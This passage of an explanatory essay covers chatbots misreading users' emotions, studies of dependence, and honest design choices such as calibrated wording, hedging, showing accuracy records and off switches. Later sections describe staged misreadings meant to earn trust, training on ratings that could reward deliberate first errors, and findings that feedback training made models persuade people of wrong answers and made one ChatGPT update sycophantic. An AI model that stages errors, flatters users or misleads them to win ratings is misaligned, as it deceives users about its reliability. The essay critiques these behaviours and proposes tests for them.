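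Disclosure doesn't always increase. PAIR's users, for example, wrote shorter messages as the two weeks went on. When users do disclose more, a chatbot may become more persuasive, as it seemed to for Drew in Sen and Lee's small self-correction group.

This sequence leads users to depend on the chatbot for comfort. Dependence on its judgement probably develops differently, because a user who says "I'm not angry" has consulted their own feelings and overruled the chatbot. Doing this regularly might even protect them from relying on its judgement. The greater risk may come from misreadings that nobody corrects, since a label can shift what people say they feel, as Hollis and colleagues found with skin conductance. It could also be risky for the chatbot to correct an error the user hadn't noticed, because the user may conclude that it knows their feelings better than they do.

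### When misreadings keep people away

Misreadings could instead remind users that they are talking to a machine and keep them from becoming dependent. The most common concern in the diary study, raised by 13 of the 24 participants, was that the AI failed to understand their situation or gave misleading advice. A Character.AI chatbot began flirting with one person who was describing their worries. When another described a traumatic childhood experience, the message was flagged under OpenAI's content policy.

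Volpato and colleagues report that such concerns reduced trust or prevented it from forming. But awareness of the AI's limits didn't always stop people from becoming close to it. One participant said the AI wasn't really understanding them "on a semantic or an emotional level", but also that it had come to seem like a friend, maybe a "best friend".

The figure of 13 combines people who felt misunderstood with people who worried about bad advice, so it doesn't show how many had their feelings misread. The study also included only people who already used AI for emotional support at least once a week. This excluded anyone who had given up after a few misreadings, so the study is a poor test of whether misreadings drive people away.

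In some of the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, people kept talking to a chatbot after it had badly missed the point. When one man told Replika that his wife was having an affair, it asked for his name. He was furious, but he kept asking for concrete advice until he got some. A woman who felt that her chatbot was blaming her for her relationship problems continued to confide in it. A third user, whose sense of humour clashed with that of a chatbot they had just met, turned down its offer of friendship. The first two may have persisted because they wanted help with something serious.

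People who are already attached to a chatbot can also leave it, but leaving may hurt. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one chatbot over more than a year. After an update made the chatbot colder and more distant, the user felt rejected, went through something like grief, and stopped using it. The cause was a change in warmth rather than a misread emotion, but the case suggests that disappointment can end dependence that has already formed.

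### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Studies that followed larger groups give a better idea of how attachment and use change over time. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether using one makes people lonelier or more dependent than going without.

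At the end of the study, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier (regression coefficient 0.03), socialised less (−0.05), and scored higher for emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04), after adjusting for their earlier scores. But participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, and people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk for longer. Most used ChatGPT very little (the average was 5.3 minutes a day), and average emotional dependence after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

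People assigned personal topics ended up slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics (a coefficient of −0.06), though slightly lonelier. This complicates the idea that confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent on it. Text users were more dependent than users of either voice. Fang and colleagues adjusted these comparisons for time spent, which differed between the groups, so the comparisons are weaker causal evidence than the random assignment suggests.

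The researchers measured how empathetic ChatGPT seemed, but not whether it read feelings correctly. People who thought it recognised and cared about their negative emotions socialised more with other people. Those who trusted it more were more dependent on it, as were those who thought it was affected by their emotions. Feeling recognised may therefore matter less for dependence than believing that the chatbot shares the feeling. However, the researchers asked about these perceptions only at the end, when dependence might already have changed how people saw the chatbot.

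### Feeling less understood but missing it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely by adjusting the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make it anything from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, which each person talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also varied whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model could draw on earlier chats.

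Versions that sought a relationship raised perceived understanding by about 10 points out of 100 compared with versions that avoided one, and raised separation distress (sadness when the conversations ended) by 6 points. Over the month, however, perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, while separation distress rose by 1.9. If people had become attached because they felt increasingly understood, both measures should have risen. The increase in distress came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the approaching end of the study.

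Another result counts against the claim that a chatbot becomes hard to replace once it knows the user's history. People noticed when the model could remember earlier chats, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 when it couldn't. But memory had little effect on most of what Kirk and colleagues measured. They didn't test whether remembering a correction has a stronger effect than remembering someone's job or family.

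The results support a link between emotional conversation and reliance. People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew over the month. They were also more willing to disclose personal information, and that gap more than doubled, from 4 points to 9. This seems to conflict with what Fang and colleagues found for personal topics, but the measures differ. Kirk and colleagues asked whether people acted on the AI's advice or wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions, whereas Fang and colleagues asked whether people needed it and were distressed without it.

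Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of people showed signs of dependency forming, meaning that they missed the AI more over time but liked it less. The researchers sorted everyone into four patterns, so this group can include people whose ratings barely changed. The comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

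To measure behaviour as well as ratings, the researchers let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a separate trial who had talked to it only once. This could indicate attachment, but people might also say goodbye out of politeness to an AI they talked to every day.

### Replika, word games and a year of Character.AI

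Unlike the other two trials, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group that didn't use a chatbot. It randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika.

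Based on the trial, a few weeks with a companion chatbot probably doesn't have a large effect on the average person's loneliness. However, the participants hadn't sought out a companion, and people who seek one out may respond differently.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, by which time 108 had stopped using it. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start later disclosed more and used them more for companionship. But disclosing more at the start didn't predict more intensive use or more companionship use a year later. Intensive use may therefore lead to disclosure more than disclosure leads to intensive use, whereas the proposed sequence requires disclosure to come first.

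At the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea that chatbots displace human company. But the survey measured chatbot use and in-person contact at the same time, so it's equally possible that people with less company turned to chatbots. The link between engagement and well-being through in-person contact was also very small, with well-being 0.02 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of engagement.

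### What developers have published

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI has estimated how often people show signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and puts the figure at roughly 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. The share of users is small, but it amounts to 15,000 people for every 10 million weekly users. The estimate covers signs of attachment, so it could easily miss someone who shows no affection for ChatGPT but relies on it to tell them what they feel.

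Anthropic studied people who sought emotional support from its chatbot, Claude. According to Volpato and colleagues' summary of the results, users expressed more positive feelings as a conversation went on, and Claude rarely challenged them except for safety reasons. Users could feel better by the end of a conversation whether they were using the chatbot in a healthy way or becoming dependent on it. As reported in these two sources, neither company's findings connect attachment to how often the chatbot misread people.

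### Misreading and repair as an intermittent reward

Misreadings and corrections may together strengthen a habit, as near misses and wins might keep someone at a slot machine. The idea comes from B. F. Skinner and Charles Ferster's research on learning. As *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) explains, behaviour is more persistent when a reward comes after an unpredictable number of attempts than after a fixed number. If being understood is the reward, a chatbot that sometimes misreads its users and then gets it right might be harder to give up than one that is always right.

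Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* has a superficially similar design, in which rare failures interrupt a run of successes, but it measures how people react to a failure, not whether they keep trying to obtain a reward. Kirk and colleagues found that people missed the AI more while liking it less. This would fit the hypothesis, but the study didn't vary how often the AI made mistakes.

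The slot-machine comparison fits user-prompted corrections poorly because a chatbot will usually accept a correction such as "I'm only tired", which makes the reward for correcting it predictable. Only the accuracy of its first reading is uncertain. An experiment could give several groups equally accurate readings, vary whether the errors came at regular or unpredictable points, and correct them for only some groups. The chatbot would then start misreading feelings more often, and the researchers would measure how long people in each group kept using it.

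### Choosing people anyway

Feeling understood doesn't seem to be enough to replace human company, since people often don't choose the listener that makes them feel most understood. In a Social Science Research Institute *Q&A* (2026), the Penn State psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger describe an "AI empathy choice paradox". People in their studies rated AI responses as more empathetic than human ones, and AI made them feel more heard, yet they still preferred to receive empathy from a person. Even trained crisis responders usually got lower ratings than the AI, and frequent AI users weren't more inclined to choose it.

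This is good evidence that feeling understood by a chatbot needn't lead people to prefer it. But the participants could choose a human, though only a stranger. At two in the morning the choice may be between a chatbot and nobody, and people who prefer humans can still come to depend on the chatbot. One self-described dependent user in the survey by Milton and colleagues turned to AI for support "when no humans are available".

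### Who seems most exposed

The evidence about who is most likely to become dependent is weak because it comes mainly from exploratory analyses of many traits. Fang and colleagues found that people who had used companion chatbots before the study were more emotionally dependent at the end of it, though they may have brought existing habits with them. Older participants were also more dependent, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that younger people were more likely to have used AI for companionship. These findings are compatible because using a chatbot for company isn't the same as depending on it.

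Some personal accounts suggest that loneliness raises the risk of dependence. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes someone who had moved away and "disconnected from society" but felt loved by a chatbot. Such accounts can't show how many lonely people use chatbots without trouble. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, how human Replika seemed to its users had almost no correlation with their loneliness at the start (0.03), but it did correlate with wanting company or support at that moment (0.40). People who found Replika more human also reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones.

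People with mental health problems might be at greater risk if chatbots misread them more often, as AttuneBench's small sample suggested. Volpato and colleagues excluded anyone taking mental health medication, so the diaries they collected can't show how such users respond to being misunderstood.

People who find it hard to identify their own feelings (alexithymia) should be the most at risk of depending on a chatbot's judgement, because they have the least sense of their own feelings to check it against. Fang and colleagues list alexithymia among the traits associated with low loneliness and high socialising after four weeks. That may be reassuring about these people's comfort, but the study didn't measure whether they had started to rely on ChatGPT to identify their feelings.

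## What honest design would require

Here, an emotion-reading system is honest if what users see gives them an accurate idea of how often it reads them correctly. A system can fail this standard even when its individual statements are true. If a user says they're tired and a chatbot replies, "You're right, you're tired," the reply is true, but someone who hears it every week may conclude that the chatbot is good at reading moods. A mediocre system can meet the standard if, for example, it's right on four evenings out of ten and its users expect about four.

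A company could check this by comparing the accuracy that users expect with the accuracy they get, separately for valence and arousal.

Telling users the error rate matters most when a chatbot's reading of their emotions might change what they do next, as "You're angry with your sister" might. Many people would object that they talk to a chatbot for comfort and don't want its error rate any more than they'd want a friend's. That's fair for much of what chatbots produce, such as "That sounds like a hard day", because it claims very little and nobody will act on it.

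### Asking before asserting

A chatbot can avoid many misreadings by asking how the user feels. The answer is a self-report, so the system doesn't have to guess. But asking can still lead users to trust the chatbot more than they should.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people an AI assistant's advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone received three pieces of advice, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task, such as a deadline for installing the lock. The errors were practical and did not involve feelings.

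| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong advice accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing the advice | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Feeling understood, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The gap between accepting correct and wrong advice was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them, so the questions did little to help people tell good advice from bad. They mainly made people more compliant, even though trust ratings didn't differ significantly. People were also more likely to accept an error if one of the questions had been about that part of the decision (60% versus 43%).

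The advice that followed the questions also reflected people's preferences, so some of the extra acceptance may have come from a better fit. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of better fit from the effect of asking. Either way, a chatbot that asks about someone's feelings and then offers advice could get the same unearned credit. It would help to separate what the user reported from what the chatbot added, as in "You said you're tired. I'm guessing it's the late shifts."

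An open question is also hard for people who can't name what they feel. Offering a few possibilities helps, but it can steer the answer, as the labels on a skin-conductance signal changed what people reported. The list should at least include "something else" and "not sure".

### Wording that matches measured confidence

Many emotion models attach a probability to each reading. The probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, readings with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Developers check this by sorting readings into bands of similar confidence and measuring the accuracy of each band.

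An emotion model's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy. *A Trustworthy Method for Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2025) notes that most current deep-learning models are more confident than they are accurate. A newer model, *UEmo-D1* (2026), did better on some datasets, particularly when its confidence was above 50%, but remained overconfident on others.

A well-calibrated system can still mislead users if it was calibrated against the wrong labels. Suppose 80% confidence in anger means that four out of five strangers would call the message angry, but only half of the people who write such messages report feeling angry. Telling a user "You're very probably angry" would then overstate the case. To word these claims honestly, designers need to calibrate confidence against what people reported feeling before they saw the system's inference.

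The designer then has to turn the number into words. Research on this has mostly used factual questions. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to express uncertainty, which can lead people to rely too much on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues (2024) tested different phrasings. According to the summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal version ("there is an uncertainty, but...") worked less well.

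Recent experiments have been less encouraging. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, versus 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence one. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

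Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason for the weak effect. Some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right, others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, and one assumed that high confidence meant the system had double-checked. With emotion readings, users could also easily mistake "70% angry" for a measure of how angry someone is. Words such as "maybe" are less precise but avoid this problem.

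Showing more detail about a model's uncertainty can backfire. Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and displayed a language model's uncertainty in different ways. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more. A score for the whole answer, or for each step of its reasoning, made them less confident in their own answers. No display reliably improved their accuracy. A similar loss of confidence would be worse in emotion inference, because only the user's own sense of the feeling can expose a misreading.

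Expressing uncertainty also helps only if users can judge the uncertain cases better than the system can. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which showing people the AI's confidence didn't improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Users can tell whether they're sad far better than a chatbot can, so they have good reason to overrule it when it expresses uncertainty. But they may be no better than the chatbot at judging how agitated they are.

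### When admitting doubt raises trust

Admitting uncertainty can make a system seem trustworthy. In interviews for *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), a study of self-driving cars and pedestrians, 12 people said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, which some took as a sign of honesty. Eight said they would trust it less. But participants' trust ratings were higher when the car displayed high confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites other research in which reliable expressions of uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

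A company could exploit the trust that hedging earns by adding "I might be wrong" to everything. The extra trust is deserved only if the chatbot hedges wrong readings more often than right ones. Suppose 60 out of 100 readings are right, and the chatbot hedges 30 of the 40 wrong readings and 15 of the 60 right ones. Of the 55 unhedged readings, 45 (82%) are right, compared with only 15 of the 45 hedged ones (33%). Users who notice the difference can rely on the chatbot more selectively. If it hedges every reading, they learn nothing about which to believe, and any increase in trust comes from its apparent modesty.

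Constant hedging can also tire or hurt someone in distress. If a person writes that their father died this morning, a chatbot shouldn't reply that they may be experiencing sadness, because the hedge could sound like doubt about their grief. It should hedge its own inferences but never the user's statements, and it doesn't need to infer a feeling that is already plain. It can explain its limits once, at a calmer moment, and afterwards hedge only when another reading of the user's feelings would change its reply.

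If a message suggests even a small chance that someone is thinking of suicide, the chatbot should ask about it directly, because missing the risk is far worse than asking an unnecessary question. Asking is honest as long as the chatbot doesn't present the risk as a certainty.

### Declining to guess

A system can also withhold its least reliable readings. Suppose it's right about 45 of the 60 messages that are easier for it to read and 15 of the 40 that are harder. If it names a feeling only for the easier ones, the accuracy of the readings users see rises from 60% to 75%. Users shouldn't expect 75% accuracy on every message, so the system has to make clear that it sometimes can't identify the feeling.

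Honest design may leave users less satisfied. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people each 18 responses to factual questions. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. When two of the 18 responses were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When four were refusals, a reason raised it only from 1.24 to 1.41, which wasn't a statistically significant increase.

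Refusals didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate either. The five groups, including the one that saw no refusals, didn't differ significantly in their overall ratings of the system. But people with a strong need for definite answers gave lower ratings to systems that refused.

Declining to answer is probably less of a problem when a chatbot discusses feelings. Refusing to answer a factual question leaves the person with nothing, but a chatbot can decline to name a feeling and still respond to what the user said, such as a mention of a long shift. Users might not notice that it declined, which makes the conversation smoother but teaches them little about how often the system is unsure.

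### Showing past hits and misses

Designers can most directly tell users how often a system reads them correctly by showing its record. Examples of its predictions seem to be a poor substitute. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in Britain to judge an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Some first saw examples of confident predictions and others saw unconfident ones, but the two groups' trust didn't differ reliably. Trust also didn't become better calibrated as people worked through the cases, perhaps because they didn't see the correct diagnoses.

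Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they received, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the system's accuracy. Because accuracy differed between sets, that gap would vary between them even if everyone gave the same trust rating. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained a further 5.4%.

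Only the user can judge whether an emotion reading was right, so a record of readings needs the user's help. Users should report how they feel before they see the system's reading. Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues (2024), in *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, built a web form that asked people how they felt and then showed them how face-reading software had classified their photograph. After about a week of use, participants described recurring kinds of error. An ordinary chatbot could do the same on randomly chosen evenings. It shouldn't count a user's silence as a correct reading, or include readings that only repeated what the user had told it.

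A personal record based on few readings gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If 12 of 20 readings matched, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, and the estimate for arousal alone would be even less certain. The user also has to check the readings, which is tedious for someone who only wants to talk. A company could start with the average for all users and give more weight to the personal record as it grows, but the average may badly overstate accuracy for people the system often misreads.

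Published tests could supply those averages. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures based on the same test items. One is a pass-or-fail benchmark for deciding whether a system is safe enough for a given role, such as wellness support. The other is an index with separate scores for sensing emotions, explaining them, responding and adapting to the person. If a system performs well overall but mishandles disclosures of self-harm, a single average would hide that failure.

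The chatbot company Inflection AI funded the proposal, which has no results yet. Its complementary measures include users' ratings of empathy and trust, and a chatbot could score well on these by creating the impressions that an honest test should check. To meet the standard here, the sensing score would have to use self-reports, preferably from longer conversations as well as single messages.

### Explaining a reading and a correction

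Explanations let users judge a reading for themselves. In the working E-meter, they helped some users but lowered others' opinion of the system. Nahulanthran, Vered and colleagues (2024), in *I think you need help! Here's why*, tested explanations with software that reads facial expressions. Twenty people played a navigation game in which the software offered a hint if they looked surprised or showed a negative emotion for most of two seconds. Half first watched a five-minute video about which emotions and facial movements triggered hints, and could check during the game which movements had led to a reading.

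The group with explanations triggered an average of 2.76 hints per game, compared with 0.66 in the other group, and had fewer collisions (0.32 against 0.99). They also accepted more of the hints and trusted the system more. Their overall scores and completion rates weren't significantly better.

In a study by Nahulanthran and colleagues, players in a second game could move only by making the right faces, and those who had seen explanations scored about twice as high as those who hadn't. The players had learned to operate the software, but someone who scowls to get a hint isn't necessarily angry, so the explanations may have raised trust while making the emotion readings less accurate. The researchers didn't compare the readings with what players felt, and they note that future research should check whether explanations produce an appropriate level of trust.

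A chatbot's explanation of how it inferred an emotion may also be false. Developers can test "I took your short sentences for anger" by rewriting the message in longer sentences and running it again. If the chatbot still infers anger, the explanation is probably false. Without such a test, the chatbot can still report what changed and where the new answer came from: "I've changed this to tired because you told me."

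In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adapted an AI's explanations to how much each user trusted it. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI's next recommendation came with reasons to believe it if trust was below 5, and with reasons it might be wrong if trust was above 8.

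Extreme trust, whether high or low, was associated with worse decisions. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Adapting the explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Always showing supporting explanations was less useful and made the doctors' decisions worse. A smaller test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave similar results on the science questions.

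| Measure | Standard advice | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The method would be harder to use in conversations about feelings. Participants reported their trust after every problem, and the researchers' attempts to estimate trust from behaviour worked poorly. A chatbot that guessed at users' trust would be inferring another state, besides emotion, that it can't read well. The thresholds also depended on how much people trusted the system, whether or not it deserved that trust. Someone who rightly gave an excellent system a 9 would still see arguments against its advice. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and recommend telling users if an assistant is modelling their trust.

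They also found that a ten-second pause for thought reduced overreliance when trust was high. A ten-second message falsely claiming "The AI is thinking..." didn't improve decisions when trust was low.

### Switching inference off

Offering an off switch shows respect for people who don't want a machine to judge their feelings, but the word "off" can mislead. A tutoring program that hid its emotion label could still slow down whenever it classified a student as frustrated. An honest setting would list separately whether the system names feelings, adapts its replies to them, stores a history of moods, and reads the user's voice, face or pulse.

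Emotion inference is easier to turn off for sensor data than for text, because a company can stop analysing the data for emotion. Developers can test this by playing a voice assistant the same words in a cheerful and a miserable tone. If the replies differ systematically, the assistant is still inferring emotion. A language model, however, can't respond sensibly to "I hate my life" while ignoring the feeling in it. A company can therefore promise that its text chatbot won't label or record moods, but not that it won't respond to them.

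Switching off emotion inference might also hide signs that someone is in danger. A company could keep a narrow check for suicide risk running and explain this beside the switch. Some users would object even to this check, so they should at least know about it before they confide in the chatbot.

### The tired user and two chatbots

These choices produce quite different versions of the exchange with the tired user. In both versions below, the chatbot makes the same mistake.

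| Moment | Wording that flatters the system | Wording that informs the user |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | "I can tell you're angry tonight." | "You might be annoyed, but it's hard to tell from a few words." |
| After the user says they're only tired | "I'm so sorry. I can feel how exhausted you are, and I understand you better now." | "Tired, not annoyed. I guessed wrong, and thanks for telling me." |
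| Two weeks later | "I always know when you're worn out." | "I've checked 20 of my guesses with you, and 12 were right." |

"I can tell" implies an ability that a few clipped sentences can't support, while "might" marks the reading as a guess. In the second row, "exhausted" is stronger than what the user said, so the apology adds a new inference about intensity. "I can feel" suggests that the chatbot shares the feeling. "I understand you better now" implies that the chatbot has learned something, although it has only repeated the user's answer. In the informing version, the chatbot credits that answer to the user.

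The last row matters most. A user who hears only "I always know" may remember the successes and forget the rest, whereas "12 of 20" gives them a figure they can use. The informing version can still be warm. Adding "I'm sorry the day was so long" would show sympathy without claiming skill.

An honest chatbot would sound less impressive than a flattering one, and users might well rate it lower. A company that judges its chatbot by ratings therefore has a reason to choose the flattering version, and perhaps to create opportunities for it to flatter users.

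### Staged errors and corrections

Suppose a company's software correctly infers that a user is tired. It displays "angry" anyway, then changes it to "tired" a moment later, because testing has shown that people like a chatbot that catches its own mistakes. The user sees every step, and the final reading is right.

The display is deceptive because it presents "angry" as the system's estimate when the system had a different one. It also gives users a false belief about how well the system catches its errors, which matters to them. Simulated self-editing is milder, because swapping synonyms suggests that the system reconsidered but not that it caught a mistake.

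Deception can benefit the person deceived. In a 2013 paper on benevolent deception, Eytan Adar, Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan described a telephone exchange that, when it failed, connected callers to a wrong number. Callers assumed they had misdialled and tried again. The paper also discussed a rehabilitation robot that understated how hard patients were pushing so that they pushed further than they thought they could, which may have helped them recover.

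There is a similar argument for staged misreadings. A wrong guess can get a reluctant person talking, because it is easier to deny being angry than to explain what you feel without a prompt. Seeing the machine make mistakes might also teach people to question its judgement rather than depend on it. If so, a few deliberate errors could do more good than consistently correct readings.

That last benefit doesn't require lasting deception. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert fake images of weapons to keep security staff alert. The staff know this, and the machine identifies each fake immediately afterwards. A chatbot could do the same for users who had agreed to it: "That one was wrong on purpose, and you caught it." Users would learn how well they spot errors, and the system wouldn't get credit for correcting a mistake it had planted.

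The other benefit may not require deception either. An honest "I can't tell whether you're angry or tired" also gives people something to respond to. Even placebos can work without deception. In a 2010 trial by Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues, 59% of patients with irritable bowel syndrome reported adequate relief after taking pills they knew were placebos, compared with 35% of those who received no pills.

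I don't think a chatbot's deliberate mistake would be justified even if it led a lonely person to open up who otherwise wouldn't have, and left them better off. The company can't know in advance whom it will help, it profits from the extra trust, and the harm falls on users who later act on wrong readings. Prior consent and prompt disclosure could excuse a staged error, but the hope of a benefit alone couldn't.

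### Corrections that nobody planned

Training could produce staged corrections even if no designer wanted them. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of conversations, which makes highly rated behaviour more common. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that people give an average of 5.6 out of 7 to a conversation in which the chatbot reads them correctly at once, 5.9 to one in which it misreads them and gracefully recovers, and 4 to one in which it never recovers. If it recovers with probability *q*, opening with an error earns more on average when

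5.9*q* + 4(1 − *q*) > 5.6

This is true if *q* is above about 84%. Recovering from a wrong guess is easy when users supply the answer, so training could favour a wrong first guess even when the model had enough information to guess correctly. This could happen even if the model had no concept of deception.

Training on human feedback has already had related effects. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that it made language models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right, although the researchers hadn't told the models to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 points on a programming task. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too agreeable, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Neither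 case involved corrected emotion readings, so it is still unknown whether training has produced staged ones.

Developers could test for performed errors by giving a model the same messages in two settings. In one, the model gets a single chance to name the feeling. In the other, the setup indicates that the conversation will continue. If the model's first readings are clearly less accurate in the second setting, some of its errors are probably performed. Developers could reduce the incentive by rewarding the accuracy of first readings, measured against users' private self-reports, as well as how much people liked the conversation. Even if nobody intended the errors, the result would not be honest, because users would form the same false belief. A company that can run this test is responsible for what it would find.

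### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as face, voice or pulse. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025, this includes inferring emotion from how someone types but not from what they write. The Act also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a voice assistant that inferred anger would count, but one that inferred only tiredness wouldn't.

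Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission's non-binding guidelines limit it to inferences from such data, in line with the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems. On that reading, an employer may not analyse the voices of call-centre staff for anger, but the ban doesn't stop it from analysing the wording of their emails.

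Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use an emotion recognition system have had to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, with an exception for some law enforcement. Chatbot providers have also had to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Neither rule requires telling people how often the system is wrong.

Elsewhere, the Act does require providers to state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, because it classes the emotion recognition systems it permits as high-risk. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027. The instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, which doesn't have to pass the accuracy figure on to the person whose feelings the system infers. The Act also doesn't specify whose labels should count as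 correct, so a company could report how well its system matches observers' labels.

In the United States, New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers some of what the EU definition leaves out, explicitly including systems that detect emotional signals in text. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure for suicide risk and a notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027.

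Illinois went further in 2025 by barring licensed professionals from letting AI detect therapy clients' emotions or mental states. General consumer law also prohibits misleading claims, so a company could face legal action for advertising a false accuracy figure, or perhaps for staging corrections. But none of these state laws requires a companion chatbot to tell users how often it misreads them.
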